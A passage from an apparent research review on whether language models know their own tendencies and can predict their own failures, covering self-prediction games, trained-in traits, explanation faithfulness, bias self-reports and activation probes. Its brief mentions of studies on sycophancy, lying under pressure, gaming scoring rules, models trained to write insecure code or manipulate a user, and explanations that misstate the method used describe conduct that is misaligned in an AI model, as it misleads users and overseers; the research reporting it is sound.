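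### Anticipating an answer in order to avoid it

Ackerman tested something similar without any special training, using the Second Chance Game. A model first takes a multiple-choice test. Later it sees one of the questions again with its earlier answer blanked out. The prompt says that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and instructs the model to choose a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered. This requires more than the delegation game described earlier, in which a vague sense of knowing or not knowing is enough.

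Any change in a prompt can alter some answers, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version with a message that the model's response was "lost in transmission". The score is how much more often the model changes its answers after a message that it was wrong than after the neutral one, divided by the largest possible increase. If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% after the message that it was wrong, its score is 30/80, or 0.375.

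Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Ackerman also checked whether simpler strategies could produce a positive score. Nearly all the models did better than chance on questions they had originally got wrong, which they would not have done by choosing at random. Most models that switched went to the option they had ranked second the first time, which suggests they were not just picking an option they found implausible. Several models did spread their probabilities more evenly across the options, as they would if they were somehow adding noise to their choice. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had raised scores on both sets of questions that none of these strategies could explain.

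The models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure of them. A model that simulates its earlier answer should do the opposite, because an answer it was sure of should be the easiest to identify and so to avoid. The models may have failed to foresee their favourite answers, or they may have foreseen them and given them anyway, which in Nelson and Narens's terms would be a failure of control. The game can't distinguish these explanations.

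### Naming a trained-in trait

A model that can predict a single answer does not necessarily know its own tendencies. To study tendencies, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it to them, in *Tell Me About Yourself*. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure".

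In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reran three of these settings. They trained one model to prefer gambles to smaller but certain rewards, another to write code with security holes, and a third to manoeuvre a person into saying a secret word. They then asked for short answers to questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" After a very small change to the weights, 100% of the answers about risk and 85% of those about code counted as self-aware. For the two secret words, 66% and 56% did.

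This small change works along a single direction in one layer of the model. The researchers got similar results without changing the weights, by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations. This suggests that a constant push towards risk makes a model more likely both to choose a gamble and to answer "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. The model could then describe itself correctly without any information about its own choices.

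Bozoukov and colleagues also found no signs that the models had a general ability to describe themselves. The directions for risk and insecure code had almost nothing in common. When they applied the risk direction to questions about insecure code, only about a fifth of the answers counted as self-aware.

Error tendencies would probably be harder for a model to describe. Researchers deliberately trained the trait in these experiments into the model using many consistent examples, whereas an error tendency such as a preference for the first option appears only under certain conditions and at a certain rate. Some of the questions also revealed much of the answer. In one, researchers told the model that it had been trained to choose between two lotteries in a particular way and asked only which way.

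*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) comes closer to the quantitative reports a self-model needs. Fine-tuning taught models to give particular weights to the attributes of the options they chose between, and the models could report those weights accurately, including the direction and size of each attribute's influence. Further training made the reports more accurate, even for some decisions that the fine-tuning had not covered. Most of the evidence concerns preferences that researchers instilled, so it bears only indirectly on errors that arise by accident.

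### Explaining one decision

When a model explains how it reached an answer, it may describe a textbook method instead of the one it used. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when asked for its method, the model described the one children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

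The answer was right, but the explanation would make a self-model of error less accurate. A model that relied on it would check for forgotten carries, while its mistakes on harder sums would presumably come from a poor estimate of the total or a wrong last digit.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more value in such explanations. They gave 18 models short profiles, for instance of a patient, and asked for a verdict, such as whether the patient had heart disease, and an explanation. A second model then had to predict the first one's verdict on a similar profile that differed in one or two features. It made the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

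gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so the researchers also swapped in explanations from models of other families that had reached the same verdict. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write a chain of thought first, so access to earlier written reasoning can't fully account for it.

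This is good evidence that a model's explanation contains something an outsider's lacks, but only a little. In every family, outsiders' explanations produced at least 88% of the gain that the models' own explanations did. All the outsiders also came from other families, so Song and colleagues' objection applies here too, and a closely related model might have explained the verdicts just as well.

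Explanations can also hide a tendency. In about 6% to 15% of cases, every predictor was wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, again sparing the women. Nobody could have found this pattern from the first explanation alone. On such moral dilemmas, explanations achieved only 6% of the possible improvement in predictions, compared with 43% for predictions about diabetes.

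Another limit is that the test rewards explanations that help an observer predict the model's verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. A model could score perfectly by giving explanations that let an observer predict all its diagnoses, including the mistaken ones, while believing that every diagnosis was correct.

### Asking for biases and their rates

Few studies ask models directly what biases they have and how strong those biases are. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compares models' reports of their personality traits with their behaviour on tasks that measure sycophancy, social bias and calibration, and finds that the reports do not reliably predict the behaviour. But the reports cover traits such as agreeableness, which are only loosely related to how often a model gives in to a user.

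The most direct test is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). It used nine evaluations of tendencies such as demographic bias, sycophancy, lying under pressure and gaming a task's scoring rules. It tested six smaller models and three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The sycophancy evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, for each subject in a standard multiple-choice exam. The model was then asked to estimate that rate. Llama 3.3 70B estimated 0% for every subject.

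Blandfort and Pawar also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", to separate self-description from general knowledge about AI. They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the behavior of the model under test. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the rates. The last column gives the correlation for accuracy in each exam subject, which is the closest of the nine evaluations to a test of a self-model of error.

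| Source of the prediction | All evaluations | Accuracy by subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model about AI agents in general, after seeing those questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
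| Other models about themselves, after seeing those questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Models described themselves more accurately after seeing the test questions, but their descriptions fit other models almost as well. A model's answers about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. The answers seem to reflect a fairly accurate general picture of how AI assistants behave.

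Part of the reason may be that some behaviour offers little to know about oneself. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the measurable variation that is specific to a model as

1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation with other models' behaviour and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the share is about 56%. For accuracy by exam subject it was only about 4%, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. A model that wants to know which subjects it is bad at can therefore learn a lot from other models' results.

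On tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, the specific share was as high as 97%, but the models predicted themselves poorly there too. They saw only the opening of a long interaction and had to guess the rest, so this failure is less decisive than it seems. For sycophancy and demographic bias, their predictions added a little to what other models' behaviour already showed. That could be due to self-knowledge or just a better reading of the questions.

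The word "you" did clearly lower the estimates on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. Models working from a description put their own rates 15 percentage points lower, on average, than those of AI agents in general. If asked to estimate the size of their own biases, they would tend to underestimate them and take too few precautions. A developer without measurements would do better to ask about AI agents in general, since those answers were at least as accurate and less flattering.

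The leading models' reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement.

These results seem to conflict with those of Binder and colleagues, whose models could predict their own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the results differ because the models had to predict different things. A model can compute its answer to one prompt in a single run through its layers, so training can teach it to report a property of that answer, but no single run contains a rate across many prompts.

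They also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models improved at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the skill did not transfer broadly, and the training changed the behaviour they were learning to predict. Suppose a model gives in to users 30% of the time and learns to report that figure. If the training also lowers the actual rate to 20%, the figure it reports is now too high.

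A developer can give a model its record in the prompt without changing its weights. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured rates under other conditions, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. A record of past behaviour is therefore useful, but the model it describes has no special skill at interpreting it, and a developer can use whichever model interprets it best.

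## Testing whether a model can predict failure before it tries

A model that cannot state how often it gets long sums wrong might still recognise which of two loan schedules it is more likely to get wrong. That would be enough to decide which one to work out with a calculator. This ability is fairly simple to test. Researchers ask the model for its chance of success, have it attempt the task in a separate conversation, and compare the estimate with the result.

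*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported an early version of this test. It distinguished P(True), the probability that an answer the model has already proposed is correct, from P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. P(IK) doesn't refer to any particular answer, so it can express confidence in advance. After training, models predicted P(IK) well, and some of the skill carried over to other tasks, but their calibration on new tasks was poor.

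Later researchers have mostly asked the model to state the probability in words, which works with commercial models whose internals they cannot train or read. They have also moved from testing knowledge to testing programming and other work that a model can know how to do and still get wrong. Some have penalized failure, or asked for the probability again while the model was working.

Asking a model whether it knows an answer can give misleading results. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* describes a model that correctly named lignite when asked which type of coal is brown and fibrous. When the same question began with "Do you know the answer?", the model answered that it didn't. On another question, it answered that it didn't know when asked directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer when asked whether it knew.

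### Predicting success at programming

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) reported three experiments on programming. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed a model each task, told it not to write a solution, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. They also warned it that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The model wrote the code separately, and automatic tests checked whether the code worked.

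Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Barkan and colleagues expected newer and more capable models to do much better, but only Anthropic's Claude models did. Their overconfidence fell steadily with general capability, and their AUROC seemed to rise. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models, which showed no trend. Better programming ability doesn't seem to be enough to make a model better at predicting which programs it will get wrong.

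Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning in this experiment and the next by setting the reasoning budget to zero for Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.1 and the Claude Sonnet models from 3.7 to 4.5. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it replies, and the user may not be able to see it. A short Python function fits easily into that text, so a model could ignore the instruction, write the function and check it before reporting its confidence. The researchers would then mistake a judgment of finished work for a prediction.

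Turning reasoning off ensured that the predictions came first, but it also limits how far the results apply. People usually leave reasoning on for hard tasks, and a model might judge its chances better if it could think about what a task involves without solving it. The first two experiments can't show whether that would help.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, each model acted as a software contractor and received nine offers of programming contracts, one after another. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and received the result before the next offer. All of this stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from its record.

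To build the contracts, Barkan and colleagues took 271 tasks that all their original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine tasks, each either solvable or unsolvable. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one that declined every contract would earn nothing. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

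The prompt included an instruction to treat an accepted contract that went wrong as evidence of overconfidence, but every model still predicted too many successes on the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or the number of contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end than at the start. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

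The models that earned more had hardly improved at telling good contracts from bad ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC did not rise. Its estimates already ranked solvable tasks somewhat above unsolvable ones, but they were so high that it accepted too many tasks. Becoming more selective let it benefit from that ranking. Experience of failure can therefore improve a model's decisions even when the model gets no better at distinguishing tasks it can solve from those it can't.

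The models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates. If a contractor cares only about average profit, it should accept whenever

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 > 0

where p is its chance of success, which means whenever p is above 50%. Suppose a model estimates 80% for contracts that it completes only half the time. It expects to earn 60 cents on each and actually earns nothing, although accepting was the right decision if the estimate was right.

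For each level of accumulated profit w, Barkan and colleagues looked for the confidence threshold that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, which gives

p_T(w) · u(w + 1) + (1 − p_T(w)) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

where p_T is the threshold and u is the value the model's choices imply for a given profit. Solving this at one profit level after another gives the whole utility function. For every model, utility rose with profit, and every model was averse to risk. A threshold of 70%, for instance, would mean that losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times as much as gaining one (0.7/0.3). This caution offset some of the overconfidence.

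These results have two limitations. First, the models had to write their estimate and their decision on the same line, with the estimate first, so they may have chosen a decision to match the number they had just written. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence and abstention separately, so their experiments are stronger evidence that confidence drives decisions. Second, the contracts came from tasks that either all the models had solved or all had failed. A model could tell these apart with a good general sense of what makes programming hard, without knowing anything particular about itself.

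### Confidence during the work

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a reported problem in an existing codebase. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a short program, and estimated its chance of success after each one. A model can't complete such a task by reasoning alone, so Barkan and colleagues could leave reasoning on for some models. The first estimate came after one tool call, so it was not quite made in advance.

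The models' estimates did not always improve as they learned more about the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and of the ten models only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, which raised their AUROC at first. Their confidence then rose slowly on tasks they would fail too, and their AUROC fell below its starting level. Most OpenAI models got better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail as they worked. Reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting success, and some were worse.

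Work on research agents suggests that confidence partway through a task can predict success poorly. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult questions by searching the web, and collected a confidence score at every step. The score after the last step predicted success well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the models' token probabilities exceeded 0.60.

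The agents often changed direction. On one set of questions, 87% of the runs contained at least one phrase such as "let me try a different approach", and the average was 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search is a poor guide to success if it is about to abandon that line. Before the last such change, the correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15. It rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 over the five steps afterward. The same pattern appeared when Li and colleagues compared questions of similar difficulty. They found that letting an agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low worked better than interrupting it midway.

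### Inferring confidence from choices

The estimates in these studies are all self-reports. In the Delegate Game, described earlier, Ackerman instead infers a model's confidence from which questions it answers itself and which it passes to a teammate. The idea comes from research on animals, which can't state a probability but can skip a trial when they are unsure.

Before the game begins, the model sees 50 earlier questions and which of them the teammate answered correctly. If the teammate was right on 60% of them, the model should keep a new question when its own chance of being right is above 60% and pass it on otherwise. Nearly all the models passed on more questions to stronger teammates, so they were taking the teammate's ability into account.

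Ackerman calculated the correlation of at most 0.3 reported earlier after controlling for outward signs of difficulty. These included topic, length, the share of non-letter characters and, where available, human difficulty ratings. For some models, they also included the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

The figure of 0.3 may be too low, because it falls whenever a model keeps a question that it is confident about but gets wrong. Ackerman also calculated the entropy of each model's answers in the earlier test, which is low when nearly all the probability falls on one option and high when it is spread out. The correlation between entropy and the choice to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. The models' choices seem to track their uncertainty better than they track whether their answers are right. The models also changed their earlier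 answers on nearly 30% of the questions they kept, so the earlier test was an imperfect guide to how they would answer in the game.

Newer models generally did better, and the trend was statistically significant on three of the four sets of questions. The 17 models date from early 2024 to August 2025.

### Effort and ability

Confidence may also be the wrong thing to ask about. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 tasks, ranging from programming to translating proverbs. After each answer, the model rated from 1 to 10 its confidence, the effort the task took, its understanding and its ability, as well as three other, more emotional qualities, such as pleasantness.

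Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. The best rating beat confidence by an average of 0.07 to 0.10 in AUROC, depending on task difficulty and whether the models were open or commercial. Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates this advantage somewhat, but effort was most often the best rating and was also the least optimistic. Effort worked best for tasks that needed reasoning. For recalling facts, ability and confidence were more useful, presumably because a model either retrieves a fact or doesn't, however hard it tries.

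Effort ratings seem to depend on the model as well as the task, since larger models reported less effort on the same tasks. An effort rating could be more helpful than a confidence figure for choosing an approach. High effort might be a reason to use a longer chain of thought or a tool, while low ability might be a reason to decline.

These ratings came after the answers, so they can't show that a model knows in advance how much effort a task will take. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this separately by letting six models abstain from hard tasks, sometimes telling them to consider their confidence, effort or ability first. The table shows each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer.

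| Model | Must answer everything | May abstain | Considers confidence first | Considers effort first | Considers all three first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 27.7% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.4% | 29.3% |
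| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

Considering effort first helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticeably more than considering confidence did. For most of the other models, the difference was a point or less. When Gemini and the open models considered effort or ability, the ratings they gave before answering became more informative, but they rarely acted on those ratings.

The study's other measure, the F1 score, combines the share of abstentions that avoided a wrong answer with the share of wrong answers avoided. Claude's score rose from 0.32 to 0.59 when it considered effort. But a model that would get 28% of questions right can score about 0.84 by declining them all, so the higher F1 may partly mean that Claude abstained more often.

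### Hard tasks and bad attempts

An agent can get a good AUROC by recognising which tasks are hard, which attempts are going badly, or both. Suppose an agent succeeds on 9 of 10 attempts at an easy task and 1 of 10 attempts at a hard one. If it always estimates a 90% chance of success on the easy task and 10% on the hard one, its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives the same estimate to the attempts that succeed and the ones that fail.

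In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) measured these abilities separately. The agent, a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B), did household chores in a text simulation and stated its confidence with every action. Over the first three steps, its AUROC was 0.825 for telling tasks apart and 0.606 for telling apart attempts at the same task. The second figure is based on only 20 tasks that had both successes and failures.

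Even the higher figure depended on the agent having started. In a check on 64 tasks, the model, set to always choose its most likely output, gave exactly 50% on the first step every time. It began to distinguish the tasks only after the simulation had responded to an action.

Hathidara then trained the agent by rewarding each confidence statement with

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent with a 20% chance of success earns the most on average by stating 20%. Training raised the AUROC on the first step, before any response from the simulation, from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agent had learned to recognise hard tasks earlier. It did not get measurably better at recognising bad attempts, though a second text game did produce some improvement of that kind in the early steps.

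An agent making a choice before it starts work only needs to recognise hard tasks, because there is no attempt yet to judge. Recognising a bad attempt matters later, when the agent has to decide whether to give up and start again.

The study also shows that calibration error alone can be misleading. Training cut the agent's error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of the improvement came from learning to give low confidence estimates, which doesn't require telling likely successes from likely failures. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

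An even simpler rule, based only on step number, lowered confidence with every step. Failed attempts ran longer, so although 20% of attempts succeeded, fewer than 6% of all steps belonged to a successful one. Over whole attempts, the rule matched or beat the trained agents' AUROC. In the first three steps it did no better than chance, so Hathidara reports those steps separately.

### Models of 2026

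*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested one of the strongest open models, GLM-5.2, and two small ones on tasks that require typing commands into a computer. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, then attempted the task 32 times. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

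GLM-5.2 also had better Brier scores, which average the squared gap between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. It scored 0.21 on the easier benchmark, while the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. But always predicting a 73% chance of success, GLM-5.2's actual success rate, would have scored about 0.20. Its advantage may come mostly from better estimating its overall success rate, and the study doesn't report an AUROC that would settle this.

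On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. So a small model can sometimes tell that a task is too hard for it, but it can also be as confident as a model that can solve the task.

The evidence on commercial models is older. Kale reports one of the few results on in-advance prediction for a commercial model released in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. The table lists the age of the models in the other studies.

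| Study | Models | Released | When the model judged its chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | Llama 3 to Llama 4, GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, Claude 3.5 to Claude 4.5 | 2024–2025 | Before the task, or after each tool call |
| Ackerman | 17 models, including Claude 3, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 | 2024–2025 | By its choice, before answering |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and eight smaller open models | 2024–2025 | After answering, except in the abstention test |
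| Li and colleagues | GLM-4.7, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and two Qwen3.5 models | 2025–2026 | At every step |
| Hathidara | Qwen2.5-7B, with a check on the 14B version | 2024 | At every step |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2, Qwen3.5-9B, Tmax-9B | 2026 | Before the task |

### Designing a sound test

Suppose a firm wants to know whether its model can predict which loan schedules it will get wrong. It should ask for each prediction with reasoning switched off and end the conversation once the model has answered. The prompt should state how the model will later tackle the schedule, because its chance of success may be quite different with reasoning or a calculator. If the firm wants to leave reasoning on for the prediction, it needs tasks that the model can't finish in its reasoning, as in the software and command-line experiments.

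The firm should also ask about each approach separately, whereas the tests above generally asked for one estimate under one way of working.

Each schedule then needs several attempts under each approach. A single failure can't show whether a predicted 60% chance of success was reasonable, but four failures in ten attempts would fit it well. Repeated attempts also let the firm distinguish hard schedules from unlucky attempts. A few hundred schedules would be sensible. With 100 successes and 100 failures, a measured AUROC of 0.65 has a margin of error of about 0.08.

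Calibration and discrimination need separate scores, each compared with a simple baseline. For calibration, the baseline is a constant prediction equal to the model's average success rate on an earlier set of schedules. For discrimination, it could be the length of the schedule, or another model's estimate of how hard the schedule is. If length alone predicts failure as well as the model does, the firm can send long schedules to the calculator without first getting a prediction from the model. Comparing the model's predictions on schedules of equal length would show whether they reflect anything besides length.

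If the firm is choosing between two models, it may also want a measure of metacognitive efficiency, which is how much of the available information about success the confidence captures. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ described earlier doesn't suit open questions like these. Cacioli at first applied it to such questions and later withdrew the results. Both quantities came from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forced the ratio close to 1 whatever the model knew. The replacement is

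efficiency = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

where H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct and I is the amount of that uncertainty that the confidence removes. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the tasks where its confidence is high and on 20% of those where it is low, with equal numbers of each. Its efficiency is 0.28. One weakness is that a model that was confident only when it was wrong would score as well as one that was confident only when it was right, so the firm should check the AUROC too.

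Four small models from 2024 scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions, with confidence measured by the probabilities of answers they had already written. When Cacioli kept only the most confident half of the answers, accuracy rose from 48% to 74% for the model with the highest efficiency. For the model with the lowest efficiency, it rose from 63% to 80%, the smallest gain of the four. Confidence was least informative for all four models on science and technology, so the firm would need to repeat its test for each kind of work it gives the model.

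## Finding out what the prediction rests on

Suppose the firm runs this test and finds that the model's own predictions are a better guide than length to which loan schedules it will get wrong. The model may have some knowledge of itself, such as that it tends to lose track when the payment changes partway through. It may instead have only a general sense of which schedules are hard, which any other model would share. Or its prediction may depend on how strongly it leans towards one figure before it starts to write.

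Any of these could produce a good AUROC on ordinary schedules, but each would mislead the firm in different cases. The table shows the test researchers use for each. The test for a settled answer uses *output consistency*, which is how much a model's answers agree when it answers the same question many times, whether or not they are right.

| Possible basis | Result that points to it | Where it would mislead |
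|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of itself | Another model, given the same questions, predicts this model's results less well | Where the model has changed since it acquired the knowledge |
| A general sense of difficulty | The predictions follow what people or other models find hard | Where this model is unusually weak or strong |
| How settled the answer is | The predictions follow output consistency more closely than they follow accuracy | Where the model is sure of a wrong answer |

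### A direction learned from trivia

Researchers can look for the basis of a prediction in a model's activations before it has written a word. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, gave trivia questions to six open models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, then let the model answer and graded the result. They averaged the activations for the questions it got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other:

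w = μ_right − μ_wrong

The result is a direction, and the score of a new question is its position along that direction,

score = (h − μ) · w / |w|

where h is the list of activations for the question and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score predicts a right answer. Since the method needs only two averages, it works with little data. About 160 graded questions gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540.

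The score might reflect only clues in the question, such as an obscure subject, that are the same for every model. To check, the researchers trained a second classifier on a numerical representation of the question's text, which contains nothing from the model being tested. They used only trivia to find the direction and train the text classifier. They also asked each model to state its confidence. The table shows the range of AUROC across the six models.

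| Questions | Direction in the activations | Text of the question | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| School maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

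The text classifier did slightly better than the direction on trivia for most models, but it lost much of its accuracy on other questions. The direction kept more of its accuracy, so the activations seem to contain information about success that is more general than clues in the wording. But on simple sums, Llama 3.3 70B's stated predictions of its own success were better (0.91) than the direction's (0.84).

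The direction that works for trivia was close to useless on word problems. Directions learned from the word problems themselves did reasonably well, so the activations do contain a signal for such problems, but it is a different one. A firm that wants a probe for loan schedules would therefore need to train it on loan schedules.

These results don't establish privileged self-knowledge. A text classifier is a weak substitute for another language model, whose activations might predict the first model's success just as well.

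### Difficulty for people and for the model

To separate a model's own difficulties from those it shares with people, researchers need to know how hard each task is for both. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used about 4,000 problems from American mathematics competitions. Students' competition results give an estimate of how hard each problem is for people. The researchers measured each model's own success rate by having it attempt each problem several times.

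They then trained two kinds of probe on the same activations, one to predict human difficulty and the other to predict the model's success rate. They scored each by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the problems matches the true order and 0 when the two are unrelated. The probes for human difficulty scored between 0.83 and 0.87, while those for the model's success rate scored only 0.40 to 0.64.

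So the activations represent what students find hard much more clearly than what the model will get wrong. If the model's self-assessment relies on student difficulty, the model will take precautions on problems that are hard only for students and take none on problems that are hard only for the model.

Measurement error accounts for some of the gap. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, made only five attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time has about a 59% chance of succeeding in all five attempts, so the measured success rates are rough. But the two smaller Qwen models made 50 attempts at each problem, and their probes still reached only 0.64.

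Predicting success also became harder as the model reasoned more. The rank correlation for GPT-OSS-20B's success rate fell from 0.58 at the lowest of its three reasoning settings to 0.50 at the middle one and 0.40 at the highest. On other maths problems, the researchers predicted whether the most common of five answers would be right. The AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 while the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. This second decline is less certain because one of the three problem sets has only 30 problems, and the model failed just two of them at the highest setting.

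A model that writes a long chain of thought has many chances to change course, so its state before it starts presumably determines less of the outcome. The information may also remain in a form that a simple probe can't read. A more flexible probe restored the AUROC at the highest setting to 0.76, but it predicted the success rate much less well than the simple one, with a rank correlation of 0.11.

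Even with this loss, the probe for the model's own success predicted failures better than human difficulty did at every reasoning setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used such probes to decide which model should take each problem. A long chain of thought was often a misleading sign of trouble, because the model wrote more on problems that students find hard, including those it could solve reliably.

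### Familiar names

For questions of fact, part of the signal seems to come from recognising what the question is about. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reduced questions to their names and nouns, and probes kept much of their ability to predict whether the model would answer correctly. In the trivia experiments, among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores.

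Recognition may also influence whether a model answers. Some of the models that Cencerrado and colleagues tested replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt pressed them for an answer. These questions had even lower scores than the ones the models answered wrongly. Cencerrado and colleagues connect this with the work of Ferrando and colleagues (2025), who found directions in the activations that reflect whether a model knows about something and that causally affect whether it refuses.

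One explanation is that a model declines to answer by default, and recognising a name suppresses this tendency. A question about Einstein would activate a signal of familiarity and the model would answer, but a question about an unknown person wouldn't, so the model would say it doesn't know. The evidence above supports a link between recognition and refusal, but it doesn't show that refusal is the default.

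If the explanation is right, the mechanism will fail whenever a model has learned a name but not the fact in question. A model may have been trained on a lot of text about A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, without retaining his birth year. His name would still suppress the refusal, so the model would have to produce some year. Mistral 7B answered 1892 instead of 1882, and this question had one of the highest scores among those it got wrong.

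A model can also make the opposite mistake and refuse a question it could answer. Mistral 7B correctly gave 1948 as the birth year of the actor Jim Carter, but this question had one of the lowest scores among those it answered correctly. With a slightly stronger tendency to decline, it might have refused. Nobody traced the computation in either case, so these examples are consistent with the explanation but don't confirm it.

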